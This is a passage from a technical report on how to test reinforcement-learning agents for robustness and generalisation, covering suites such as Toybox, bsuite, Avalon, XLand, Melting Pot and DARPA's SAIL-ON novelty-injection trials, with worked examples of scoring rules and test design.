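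Keeping everything else fixed means that a low score can't be due to the agent misunderstanding a new reward or having to learn new controls. However, an agent can still succeed without using the intended skill. Albrecht and colleagues saw agents open doors by grabbing the latch and jumping, instead of lifting the latch by hand.

*TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) makes much smaller changes, within familiar Atari games. It rewrites Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that researchers can pause play, edit any part of the game's state and continue. Researchers can then test particular explanations of what an agent has learned.

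In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good players clear a column and send the ball through the gap, where it bounces along the top and destroys many bricks quickly. Researchers had suggested that trained agents learn this tunnelling strategy. Tosch and colleagues gave an agent boards with a tunnel complete except for one brick, trying every brick position, and timed how long the agent took to hit that brick. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have done about equally well on the left and the right. This agent cleared a central column very quickly and took much longer almost everywhere else. It seemed to hit the ball to the same few places whatever the board looked like.

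One set of Space Invaders variations removed some or all of the three shields that protect the player from enemy fire. Measurements covered where the agent spent its time as well as its score, and the agent kept to the same places with or without shields. The score alone would not have shown that the agent was ignoring the shields.

A range of variations can be so wide that it includes environments no agent can solve. Tosch and colleagues also launched the Breakout ball at 72 angles, five degrees apart, and the agent coped with most of them, though its scores varied a lot. It scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally, but no agent could have scored, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side forever without touching a brick or the paddle. Avalon had a similar fault. Human players attempted all 1,000 of its randomly generated test worlds, which allowed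 Albrecht and colleagues to find that one was impossible and replace it. A designer should run a reference agent, meaning one of known ability such as a person or a scripted solver, through every variation before counting failures against the agents being tested.

### Setting a difficulty scale

The best scales have a meaning outside the suite. One of bsuite's exploration experiments, deep sea, is a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row per step, moving left or right as it goes. Each move right carries a small penalty, and only an agent that moves right at every step receives the large reward at the end. The action that moves the agent right varies from square to square, so repeating one action doesn't work.

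An agent that presses buttons at random finds the reward with probability

$$P(\text{reward}) = 2^{-N}$$

in each episode. With N at 10 it succeeds about ten times in the 10,000 episodes that the experiment allows. With N at 20 it has roughly a 1% chance of succeeding even once. The sizes run up to 50, where luck is out of the question. Of the same three algorithms, only Bootstrapped DQN, which its designers built for efficient exploration, kept finding the reward as the grid grew. It was also one of the two that failed the memory experiment.

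Most disturbances have no such formula, so designers set the levels by experiment. For their real-world suite, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied each disturbance separately, noted where performance began to drop, and chose settings from the results. For example, both of their algorithms were much less sensitive to delayed rewards than to delayed observations or actions, so the mild setting delays rewards by ten steps and observations and actions by three.

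A difficulty scale built for learning algorithms may not suit trained agents. The 2020 suite makes the test harder for each body by widening the range from which it draws a physical property. For the simulated humanoid, that property is joint damping, which defaults to 0.1, and the easiest level draws it from between 0.6 and 0.8. An algorithm that trains at this level faces little variety because the range is narrow, but a policy already trained at 0.1 would be tested only on values far from its training value. For trained agents, the scale should start at the baseline and measure the distance from it.

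### One factor at a time, or several together

The five-by-five grid from the start of the report can show how quickly the number of tests grows. Suppose the designer varies three factors, each at four levels, and that the baseline grid has none of them:

- slips: 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of moves send the agent sideways
- traps: one, two, three or four places on the way to the goal where a sideways slip ends the episode without reward
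- delay: the agent sees the grid as it was one, two, three or four steps ago

Varying one factor at a time takes 12 tests, plus repeated runs of the baseline for comparison. Varying all three together takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tests. At 50 episodes per test, the first approach takes 600 episodes and the second takes 3,200, not counting the baseline. Exactly two factors change in another 48 grids, so a complete study has 125 grids, including the baseline.

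The cheaper design measures what each factor does when the other two are absent. It misses every interaction, meaning any effect that depends on factors changing together. In this grid the interactions are severe. Without traps, a slip only costs time. Without slips, a competent agent walks safely past the traps. If a share s of moves slip, and the agent has to pass k traps once each, its chance of reaching the goal is

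$$P(\text{success}) = (1-s)^k$$

With 20% slips and four traps this is 41%, although the agent succeeds every time when either factor is present alone.

Delay and slips interact too. An agent with a delayed view can still work out its position from its recent moves, as long as those moves went as intended. If some of them slipped, it no longer knows where it is, and if there are also traps, it can't tell when it is next to one. An agent could therefore do well on all 12 single-factor tests and still be useless in an environment that combines delay, slips and traps.

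Tosch and colleagues tested a trained agent on variations of the game Amidar in Toybox. The player moves through a maze that enemies patrol in fixed loops, and a jump button lets the player get past them a limited number of times. When the enemies started close to the agent, it did surprisingly well because it used up its jumps at the beginning. Removing the jumps but leaving the enemies in their usual places also made little difference. With both changes, the agent died quickly under three of the four rules for enemy movement. The exception was the rule used in training, under which the enemies follow a fixed list of positions and immediately return to their usual path wherever they start.

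Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested combinations on a larger scale. They took disturbances that had little effect on one of their algorithms when applied one at a time, and applied them all together. These included delays, noise, faulty sensors and changes to the agent's body. The agents trained under these conditions for 30,000 episodes. The table gives average returns for D4PG, one of the two algorithms.

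| Task | No disturbance | All mild | All medium | All severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Accumulated losses explain part of the drop in return on the combined task, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call surprisingly difficult. The mild setting contains about ten disturbances. If each reduced the return by 5% and the losses multiplied, 60% would remain (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The first three tasks kept 56%, 52% and 79%, so accumulation is enough to explain their results. The humanoid kept 11%. For multiplication alone to produce that, each disturbance would have to reduce the return by about 20%, which hardly fits "close to optimal". Some disturbances probably made one another worse on the humanoid, though the experiment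 doesn't identify which.

The table also shows that the scale does not work well at its upper levels. On the humanoid, performance is equally poor under the medium and severe settings. The four-legged walker did slightly better under the severe setting than the medium one, but the difference is well within the noise. If every agent fails at a level, results from that level can't show which agents are better.

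A compromise is to run the single-factor tests and add a few combined ones. In the grid, the designer could add four combined tests, one with all factors at their lowest level, one with all at their second, and so on. That makes 16 altered grids instead of 124. If the combined results are much worse than the single-factor results predict, the designer can then test pairs of factors to find the cause. Four combined tests won't catch every interaction, since they never pair a high level of one factor with a low level of another. For a safety-critical system with only three factors, I would test every combination.

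### Fixing the scoring rule

The designer should write down the scoring rule before testing any agent, because reasonable rules can give very different scores. The bsuite paper, for example, describes two rules for its memory-length experiment, both based on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with perfect play. In the main text, a run succeeds if its regret is below 75% of a random player's, and the score is the percentage of successful runs. The appendix instead places the regret itself on a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play. An agent whose regret is 60% of the random player's at every length would score 100% under the first rule and 0.4 under the second. The two descriptions also give different numbers of episodes, 10,000 and 1,000.

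Avalon uses people to fix its scale. If r is the agent's raw result on a task, then

$$S = \frac{r - r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{human}} - r_{\text{random}}}$$

so a random player scores 0 and the average person scores 1. Dividing by human performance makes a hunting task and a climbing task comparable. It also ties the meaning of the score to the people involved, who were 32 volunteers with anything from no experience of similar games to a great deal. They had two practice levels per task, so a score of 1 is well short of expert play.

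For control systems, a single score per test is often too coarse. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester propose measuring a simulated humanoid in several ways. They would count violations of each safety limit separately and report distance walked and energy used as separate rewards. They would also measure how much data the agent needs to reach a minimum standard, and how well it performs at the start, when it has learned only from another controller's records. A humanoid that walks quickly but overloads its joints would score well on distance and badly on safety, and its owner could decide whether that trade was acceptable. The 2019 paper tested no agents, but the 2020 suite put several of these measures into practice.

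### Holding out kinds of variation

Most designers keep some random seeds to test the agent on new layouts from the same generator. Beyret and colleagues show why this is not enough. They trained one agent on randomly generated mazes of two by two cells, and another in arenas with growing numbers of randomly placed walls but nothing resembling a maze. They then tested the best agent of each kind on four types of maze.

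| Trained on | 2 × 2 mazes | 3 × 3 mazes | Scrambled mazes | Circular mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 mazes | 99% | 78% | 55% | 41% |
| Random walls | 64% | 70% | 53% | 39% |

A tester who held out only seeds would have reported the 99% and concluded that the first agent could navigate mazes, but that agent failed more often than not on circular mazes. The second agent's performance fell much less from one type to the next, as Beyret and colleagues point out, but it started much lower and never overtook the first agent's. The experiment is therefore better evidence for holding out whole types of maze than for training on random walls.

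Combinations can also be held out. In one of Avalon's settings, agents train on the 16 basic tasks and encounter the four compositional ones only in the test. On a scale where 1 is human performance, IMPALA, the best of three algorithms given equal training, scored 0.247 on the basic tasks and 0.027 on the compositional ones. Ten times as much training raised these scores only to 0.274 and 0.042. Agents trained on all 20 tasks did no better on the compositional tasks than agents that had never seen them. The compositional tasks may have been too hard to show a benefit from practice, since every score on them was close to zero, though Albrecht and colleagues present this as an interesting result about generalisation.

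The strictest arrangement is to keep the tests secret. Beyret and colleagues released Animal-AI with a competition whose 300 tests stayed hidden until the end, while entrants could train their agents on any arenas they liked. At the half-way point the best entries scored around 40%, whereas people score close to 100%. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), even the best competition agents performed significantly worse than a child in all but three of the ten categories. Once the tests are published, Beyret and colleagues warn, a score means little unless researchers disclose how they trained the agent. Suites that are public from the start, like bsuite, are open to the environment overfitting described in the previous section, because designers can tune their algorithms to the known experiments.

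In the grid world, a designer could train agents with slips and traps and keep delay for the test. The test would then cover three kinds of generalisation: to new layouts with familiar slips, to new combinations of familiar factors, and to delay, which the agents would not have seen in training. These results belong in separate columns, because their average would depend mostly on how many tests of each kind the designer happened to include.

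### Average, worst case or profile

If $J_i$ is an agent's result on variation i, and there are K variations, the two simplest summaries are

$$J_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} J_i \qquad\qquad J_{\text{worst}} = \min_i J_i$$

A profile keeps a separate result for each factor or ability. Suppose two agents have these success rates on the 12 single-factor grids, with each agent equally successful at all four levels of a factor:

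| Agent | Slips | Traps | Delay | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

A has the higher average, but B does better in the worst case. The profile shows that the choice depends on delay, and A is the better choice for an owner whose sensors respond instantly. The average also depends on the mix of tests in the suite. Four more slip tests would raise A's average to 84% and leave B's unchanged.

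Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester argue for looking at the worst case because a factory needs a controller that works on every robot, not on most of them. It is a fragile number, however. One impossible variation, like Breakout's horizontal ball, gives every agent a worst case of zero. Chance also drags it down. Take an agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time on all 12 grids, and test it for ten episodes on each. The probability that at least one grid shows 60% or less is

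$$1 - (1 - 0.121)^{12} \approx 0.79$$

where 0.121 is the chance of six or fewer successes in ten. The tester would probably report a weakness that doesn't exist. Rerunning the worst grid with new episodes, and reporting only the new result, removes most of this error.

Conditional value at risk, another measure that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list, falls between the two. It is usually the average of the worst share of results, such as the worst quarter. For the grid, that means the three worst of the 12 tests, so a single unlucky result counts for less. Albrecht and colleagues recommend a different correction, the optimality gap, which measures how far an agent falls short of a target and gives no credit for exceeding it. An agent that scores twice the human level on one task and zero on another averages 1, the same as a person. Its optimality gap is 0.5, because it falls completely short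 on half of the tasks.

Designers usually draw profiles as radar plots, with one spoke per ability. The bsuite plot has seven spokes, while Dulac-Arnold and colleagues use one spoke per disturbance and a separate line for each level of difficulty. These plots make weaknesses easy to see, but the spokes are not fully independent. In bsuite, the task of balancing a pole on a cart counts towards basic learning, credit assignment and generalisation, so an agent that does poorly on it scores lower on all three.

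Each spoke is also based on fewer tests than the total. Mecattaf and colleagues gave each model four tasks three times each at every level, so one lucky trial out of 12 moves a result by eight percentage points. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) takes the more ambitious approach of inferring an agent's underlying abilities from its pattern of successes and failures across tasks. Its trial run used 30 artificial agents, including some with a single deliberate weakness and some whose behaviour only looked like object permanence.

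For most suites, designers should report the profile first, with the number of trials behind each figure, and the average last. If they also publish the result for every variation, an owner with a slow camera or a slippery floor can calculate the average that matters to them.

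## Held-out tests for agents trained on changing tasks

Suppose one agent has trained on a curriculum of increasingly hard mazes, and another has spent the same time playing tag against copies of itself. Their training rewards are not comparable, but a tester can stop their training and give both agents the same tasks, which neither has trained on. The tester must still decide how much practice to allow on the new tasks, how to combine scores from tasks with very different rewards, and how to detect unexpected abilities.

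### Transfer tests after hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, ramps and movable boxes. The agents can grab objects and lock them in place. Hiders have the first 40% of each episode to prepare while the seekers cannot move. After that, the hiders receive a reward of 1 at each step if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward.

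The hiders and seekers kept changing each other's task by learning new strategies. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and the hiders soon learned to move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, so the hiders began locking every box first. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned this defence, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock everything. An Elo rating can show that new agents beat old ones, but not whether they do so by learning a new skill or improving an old one.

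Baker and colleagues designed five tests that use the same controls, observations and kinds of object as the hide-and-seek game. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents trained from scratch and with agents trained by intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for exploring. Here, that reward was larger when the agent reached situations it had rarely visited.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
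|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go left or right behind walls, then predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than intrinsic motivation |
| Lock and return | Find a box in a set of rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both |
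| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slightly slower to reach it |

In four of the tests, the agents kept training on the test task, and the researchers compared their learning curves. For object counting, they froze the agent's network and trained only a small classifier that read the agent's memory, so this test measures what the memory already contained.

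The differences are modest, and they come from three training runs per method (six for the blueprint test). The most surprising result is that agents that had built shelters over hundreds of millions of episodes had no head start in building one around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills are so entangled with the rest of the network that further training cannot easily reuse them. They did not test this explanation, but it points to a weakness of transfer tests. These tests measure how easily new training can draw on an ability, so a poor result doesn't prove that the agent lacks it.

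The same tests can also compare an agent at different stages of a single training run. Baker and colleagues tested copies of the agent saved at each of the six stages of the game. On lock and return, performance rose with every stage, and the last copy did 20% better than the first. On object counting, the first-stage copy beat every other copy and all the baselines, so the agent got worse at this task after the first stage, which its final score alone would not have shown. On the two building tasks, the first-stage copy, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as the later ones.

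### Putting thousands of tasks on one scale

Thousands of tasks produce too many learning curves to compare side by side, so the results need some kind of summary. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues faced this problem in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* with XLand, a three-dimensional game world that DeepMind introduced in 2021. An XLand task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and a set of co-players. Goals combine simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. A player earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is met, and an episode lasts 900 steps.

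Averaging raw rewards across such tasks can mislead because the best possible reward varies so much, a problem of scale that Whiteson and colleagues pointed out. Suppose the best possible reward is 900 in an easy task and 40 in a hard one. Agent A earns 850 in the easy task and 0 in the hard one, while agent B earns 750 and 40. A has the higher average, 425 against 395, although it fails the hard task completely and B plays it perfectly. As shares of the best possible reward, A's results are 94% and 0%, and B's are 83% and 100%.

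The best possible reward is usually unknown, so Stooke and colleagues estimated it from agents they had already trained. For an agent π and a goal g, the normalised score is

$$\text{score}(\pi, g) = \frac{\text{perf}(\pi, g)}{\max_{\pi'} \text{perf}(\pi', g)}$$

Here perf is the agent's average reward across landscapes when the co-players and their goals are the least favourable available. The maximum ranges over mixtures of the reference agents. An agent scores 1 if it matches the best result that a mixture of the reference agents can guarantee, and a new agent can score higher.

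Averaging can hide failures even when scores are normalised, so Stooke and colleagues used percentiles. They sorted an agent's scores from worst to best and recorded the value at every whole percentile from 0 to 50. One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at all 51 points and strictly better at one or more. Because the percentiles stop at the median, an agent gets no credit for excelling at only a minority of tasks. For example, an agent that plays 45% of the tasks perfectly and scores zero on the rest has a value of zero at all 51 points.

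This rule leaves many pairs of agents unranked. If one agent has 0.3 at the 10th percentile and 0.7 at the median, and another has 0.2 and 0.9, neither ranks higher. Choosing between them requires a tie-breaker, and in the later rounds of training Stooke and colleagues picked the agent with the highest 10th percentile.

Their main test set has 1,678 combinations of landscape and game, each played with seven fixed co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. The researchers used a separate validation set to guide training, and removed from it any landscape or game too similar to one in the test set. They trained five generations of agents, each learning partly from the one before, and added the best agent of each generation to the validation co-players. The validation scale therefore changed during training. Keeping the test scale fixed was sensible, because the researchers needed a fixed scale to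 tell whether later generations were better than earlier ones.

After the second generation, the best agent earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks, with a normalised score of 23% at the 10th percentile and 79% at the median. After the fifth, the best agent earned some reward on 95% of the tasks, and the scores were 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. The remaining 5% of tasks were impossible even for people. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a physics bug had put an object out of reach. Earning some reward is easy, because one rewarded step in 900 is enough.

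It is also hard to tell what ability a computer-generated task requires, so Stooke and colleagues wrote 42 tasks by hand, including Capture the Flag, hide-and-seek and stopping a rolling object, and kept them out of training. The final agent averaged 585 on these tasks. No episode can yield more than 900, so this is at least 65% of the best possible average.

### Improvement from trial to trial

The XLand agent knew its goal and usually had one attempt at each task, so its results measure zero-shot generalisation and give little evidence about whether it can learn from its mistakes. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added hidden rules to XLand so that an agent would have to experiment. In one task, the player has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. The player can create it by bringing the right pair of objects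 together, but bringing a different pair together destroys the ingredients. In an example run, their agent, AdA, scored 0 on its first trial, 13 on its second and 16 on its third.

AdA's weights stay fixed throughout the test. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the task resets but AdA's memory does not. The memory is cleared only before the next task. Bauer and colleagues ran separate tests with k = 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials, and scored only the last trial in each:

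$$S_k = \frac{\text{reward in trial } k}{\text{reference reward for the task}}$$

The reference reward came from a copy of AdA that had received extra training on the test tasks. Scoring only the last trial lets the agent explore first. The best score from k trials would tend to rise with k through luck, even for an agent that learned nothing. Such an agent's last-trial score should stay the same at every k, so a rising curve is good evidence of adaptation.

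AdA's scores rose steeply with more trials on 1,000 generated tasks whose combinations of goal and rules did not occur in training. Between one trial and 13, the 20th-percentile score rose from 0.04 to 0.61, and the share of tasks with a score above 0.8 rose from 40% to 72%. AdA had trained with at most six trials per task, so it was still using experience from more trials than it had seen per task in training. An otherwise identical agent trained on single trials did no better than AdA on the first trial, so learning to adapt had not reduced AdA's first-trial performance.

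Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-made tasks. The people first completed 23 training tasks to learn the controls. Because people remember earlier tests, each person attempted each task only once, with 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. Technical failures removed 3.4% of the 3,000 runs, leaving an average of 19.3 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials. When the researchers rescaled each group's scores to its own range, AdA's curve lay above the human one, and they concluded that AdA adapts at least as fast as people do. This comparison shows how quickly each group improved rather than how well it played, because a group that climbs from 0.1 to 0.3 can have the same rescaled curve as one that climbs from 0.1 to 0.9. Network lag also affected some of the human players.

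The researchers chose AdA's training settings by how well agents adapted on the hand-made tasks. Although AdA never trained on those tasks, using them this way probably makes it look somewhat better in the comparison with people. Its results on the 1,000 generated tasks are less biased evidence that it adapts.

Meta-World, the robot-arm suite, also separates practice from scoring, but it tests only one amount of practice, ten episodes per goal in the Farama Foundation's sample code. The agent returns to its original state before each new goal. To measure how much practice helped, a tester would also need a score without practice, as in the stateless runs of Continual Learning Bench. Testing several amounts of practice, as Bauer and colleagues did, shows how the score changes with practice.

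The two protocols also measure improvement differently. Meta-World counts an episode as a success if the arm meets the goal at any moment, so meeting it in half the time doesn't raise the score. XLand gives reward for every step on which the goal holds, which made AdA's refinement from 13 to 16 visible. For a robot that has to work quickly, I would record the time to success as well as the success rate.

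### New companions in a familiar place

When several agents share an environment, replacing some of them changes the task even if the map stays the same. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test suite based on this idea. A substrate is the physical setting, including its map, objects and rules. Agents can train in it as much as they like, and are then tested there with a background population of other agents they have never met. Each combination of a substrate and a background population is called a scenario. Melting Pot had about 85 scenarios on 21 substrates when it was released.

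New scenarios take fairly little work to make because designers can train new co-players instead of programming a new world. In Clean Up, for example, players earn reward by picking berries, which grow poorly if the river gets dirty, but cleaning the river earns nothing. The designers made a co-player that cleans only if others are cleaning. To produce such behaviour, they reward co-players for particular events during training, sometimes combine several trained behaviours with simple code, and check the result over 10 to 30 episodes.

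The main score is the average return of the tested agents alone. If m of the players are tested agents, then

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{tested}} R_i$$

In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. In others they are the minority and may have to learn the local conventions by watching. A third kind fills every place with copies of a single tested agent to see what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

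Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms, along with versions that shared reward among all the players. In two coordination games, the sharing versions of two algorithms did about as well as the ordinary ones in training but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. The sharing agents had trained only with cooperators, so less cooperative strangers could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only the sharing agents did significantly better than random.

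In a game about running chemical reactions, agents trained with the OPRE algorithm did well in training and with unfamiliar agents, but poorly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Some had specialised in part of the work and relied on others to do the rest. This dependence would matter to a fleet operator who might lose half the fleet to a recall.

Leibo and colleagues scaled the scores in each scenario so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. The worst was often a random player, and the best was often an "exploiter" trained directly on that scenario. In some scenarios, however, the exploiter scored lower than the ordinary agents, because strong opponents were hard to learn against or because it was too selfish for a game that needed cooperation. A score of 1 is therefore only the best result so far, and a stronger entrant would lower the other agents' scores. In the cooking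 games, no agent beat random play even in training, so those scenarios could not distinguish between the algorithms.

The background players are also trained programs, so a good score is weak evidence of how well an agent would interact with people. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the background players' return, since the main score would not show whether an agent did well by making everyone around it worse off.

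### Separating the agent from its training

A shared test can show which of two agents is better without showing which training method is better, because one agent may have had more experience or a larger network. When Stooke and colleagues compared their last two generations of agents, they kept the fourth training for as long as the fifth. The fifth still performed better, so extra training time alone did not explain its lead. Leibo and colleagues likewise gave every algorithm a billion steps per agent.

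The tester also needs a record of every task each agent has trained on, because a task that is new to one agent may be routine for another, particularly if a curriculum generates tasks automatically. At a minimum, the test set should exclude exact matches. Bauer and colleagues rejected any test task whose combination of goal and rules was in the training pool, but the pool could still have contained close variants. Removing near neighbours, as Stooke and colleagues did between their validation and test sets, is stricter and requires a measure of task similarity.

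Competitive agents can also play each other directly. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) compared agents from different curricula in a laser-tag game and a car-racing game. The agents played a round robin, were tested on human-designed levels and tracks based on Formula 1 circuits, and faced specialists trained on the test level or track. A round robin alone ranks agents only against the other entrants, so one new entrant with an awkward style could change the order. Fixed specialists give a steadier reference. For the racing game, Samvelyan also recorded how long each car spent on the grass, which reveals poor driving even when the car wins.

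### Abilities that nobody thought to test

Much of the appeal of open-ended training is that it produces abilities designers don't expect and so don't write tests for. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) define a process as open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will still go on to produce something that the observer considers new. They point out that confirming this about an agent would take forever. If an agent does meet the definition, any fixed list of tests for it will eventually be out of date.

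The objection applies in practice to hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues expected the defence against ramps to be the last stage, and none of their five tests involves riding on a box. In another version of the game, hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not move, then walled them in with boxes. A test of building forts around food would have given these agents a low score even though their solution was excellent.

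A good way to reduce the bias of a short hand-picked list is to sample tests from the whole space of tasks, as the main XLand and AdA test sets largely do. An unexpected ability then raises the score whenever it helps with a task in the sample, even if nobody has named that ability. But somebody still has to define the space. Stooke and colleagues restricted their test games to goals with at most three alternative ways to succeed, each with at most three conditions. They also spread the games evenly over features such as competitiveness, because a random draw could have missed important kinds of task.

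Rare tasks are a problem even for large samples. If one task in 10,000 requires a particular ability, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes at least one such task is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

Testers have to search for rare failures to find them reliably. Samvelyan describes a search method called MADRID and applies it to TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. MADRID repeatedly alters the starting positions and keeps those in which a reference player would outperform TiZero by the widest margin. It divides the pitch into 160 areas by the ball's position and stores results for each, which produces a map of different weaknesses instead of many versions of the same one. One failure it found involved the offside rule. These results should not go into an average, because the search selects bad cases on purpose. The search will miss any weakness that all the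 reference players share.

Watching the agent can reveal abilities that the score leaves out. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) gives an example from battles in the video game StarCraft. A team of agents gained a clear advantage in numbers, then fell into disorder and lost to the last remaining enemy. Its win rate was 0%, the same as a team that never fights back. After more training on the same battle, it won about 80% of the time.

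Pantè and colleagues used a model that can interpret video to watch such recordings and choose the next training task. This produced more effective curricula than the same model produced from text alone. They did not use the model to grade agents, and they note that an earlier project, OMNI-EPIC, had found video models too unreliable for judging success. For now, a tester could reasonably use such a model to choose which failed runs a person should watch, and leave the scoring to the environment.

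## Introducing new challenges during a run

In most of the tests so far, the agent meets the altered task at the start of a new run. But a task can also change while an agent is working, as when a conveyor belt speeds up halfway through a warehouse robot's shift. The robot then has to notice that its usual behavior no longer works and find an alternative. Novelty injection tests this ability by changing the environment partway through a run, usually without telling the agent.

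### One change, left in place

The tester first lets the agent work in a familiar environment until its performance is steady. The tester then changes one thing at a point the agent cannot predict and leaves it changed until the run ends. In the five-by-five grid, for example, the tester could swap the left and right controls at episode 217. The tester records whether and when the agent reports a change, how far its success rate falls, and how far and how fast the rate recovers.

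Each new challenge should change only one thing, so that the tester can tell what caused any loss in performance. The change also has to stay in place, because otherwise an agent could recover by doing nothing until the old conditions returned.

Some runs should contain no change at all. Any alarm in such a control run is false, so control runs give the agent's false-alarm rate. They also reveal drift, meaning movement in performance that has nothing to do with the change. If $S_t$ is the success rate t episodes after the chosen point, the loss due to the change is

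$$L_t = S_t^{\text{control}} - S_t^{\text{changed}}$$

Suppose an agent succeeded 90% of the time before the change and 80% of the time 300 episodes after it. The effect of the change is the gap between that 80% and the control runs' success rate at the same point, which may differ from the 10-point drop. If the agent was still learning and the control runs have risen to 95%, the change has lowered its success rate by 15 points. If its memory is filling up with useless notes and the control runs have slipped to 82%, the change has lowered it by only 2 points.

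### The SAIL-ON programme

Around 2019, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme built around this procedure. Some teams built agents, while others built the test environments and kept the changes secret. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes the eight levels into which a working group sorted the possible changes. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) contains one example of each level for Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds at pigs with a slingshot.

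| Level | What is new | Example in Angry Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | A pig or block has a new colour |
| Agents | Things with goals | A fan blows objects sideways |
| Actions | What another agent does | An air current pushes upwards harder |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | The slingshot is on the right, not the left |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | Round wooden blocks become magnetic |
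| Rules | Constraints on everything | Gravity points upwards |
| Goals | What another agent is trying to do | The air current pushes down, not up |
| Events | Happenings that no agent directly caused | A storm follows the death of the first bird |

Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* that a higher level is not necessarily harder to notice or handle. They set aside "nuisance" changes, such as a missile that flies 51 km when the agent expected at most 50. The teams also graded their changes as easy, medium or hard. For missile range, Chadwick and colleagues propose drawing from normal distributions centred on 50, 55 and 60 km, with standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3 km. These distributions overlap, so an "easy" missile would fly further than a "medium" one about one time in 17.

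*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the evaluation in Monopoly, one of the test environments. The evaluators had a library of 45 to 50 secret changes and varied when a change occurred within a narrow range that the agent teams didn't know. Agents had to respond during play, without stopping to retrain. Before the formal test, the evaluators ran each agent to check that it didn't crash, because adaptation can't be measured in a program that breaks on an unfamiliar data format.

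Whether a change matters depends on small details. In Monopoly, a player can build houses only after acquiring every property of one colour, and the two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, share a colour. If only Boardwalk becomes lime green, its owner can start building immediately, but if both do, the old strategy works as well as before.

Kejriwal and Thomas give the example of a 40-game sequence in which the change comes in the tenth game. The nine games before it are too few to establish an agent's normal win rate, because the standard error is 14 percentage points for an agent that wins about three games in four. The evaluators therefore repeated the whole sequence several times for each change.

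Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* how their agent did in trials of 100 Monopoly games against three simple programmed opponents. Independent evaluators introduced a change in one of the 100 games and kept it for the rest. The agent looked one move ahead and estimated its future income from a list of rents, prices and dice odds, rather than using a neural network trained on Monopoly. It updated the list when it saw any of these values change.

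Class changes introduce new kinds of object or action, attribute changes alter values such as rents, and representation changes rearrange the board or the colour groups. A detection counts only if the agent raised no false alarm before the change.

| Change | Agent detects | Best rival detects | Agent wins | Best rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, medium | 46.7% | 20.0% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
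| Class, hard | 48.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0% | 20.0% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, medium | 32.0% | 13.3% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32.0% | 20.0% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

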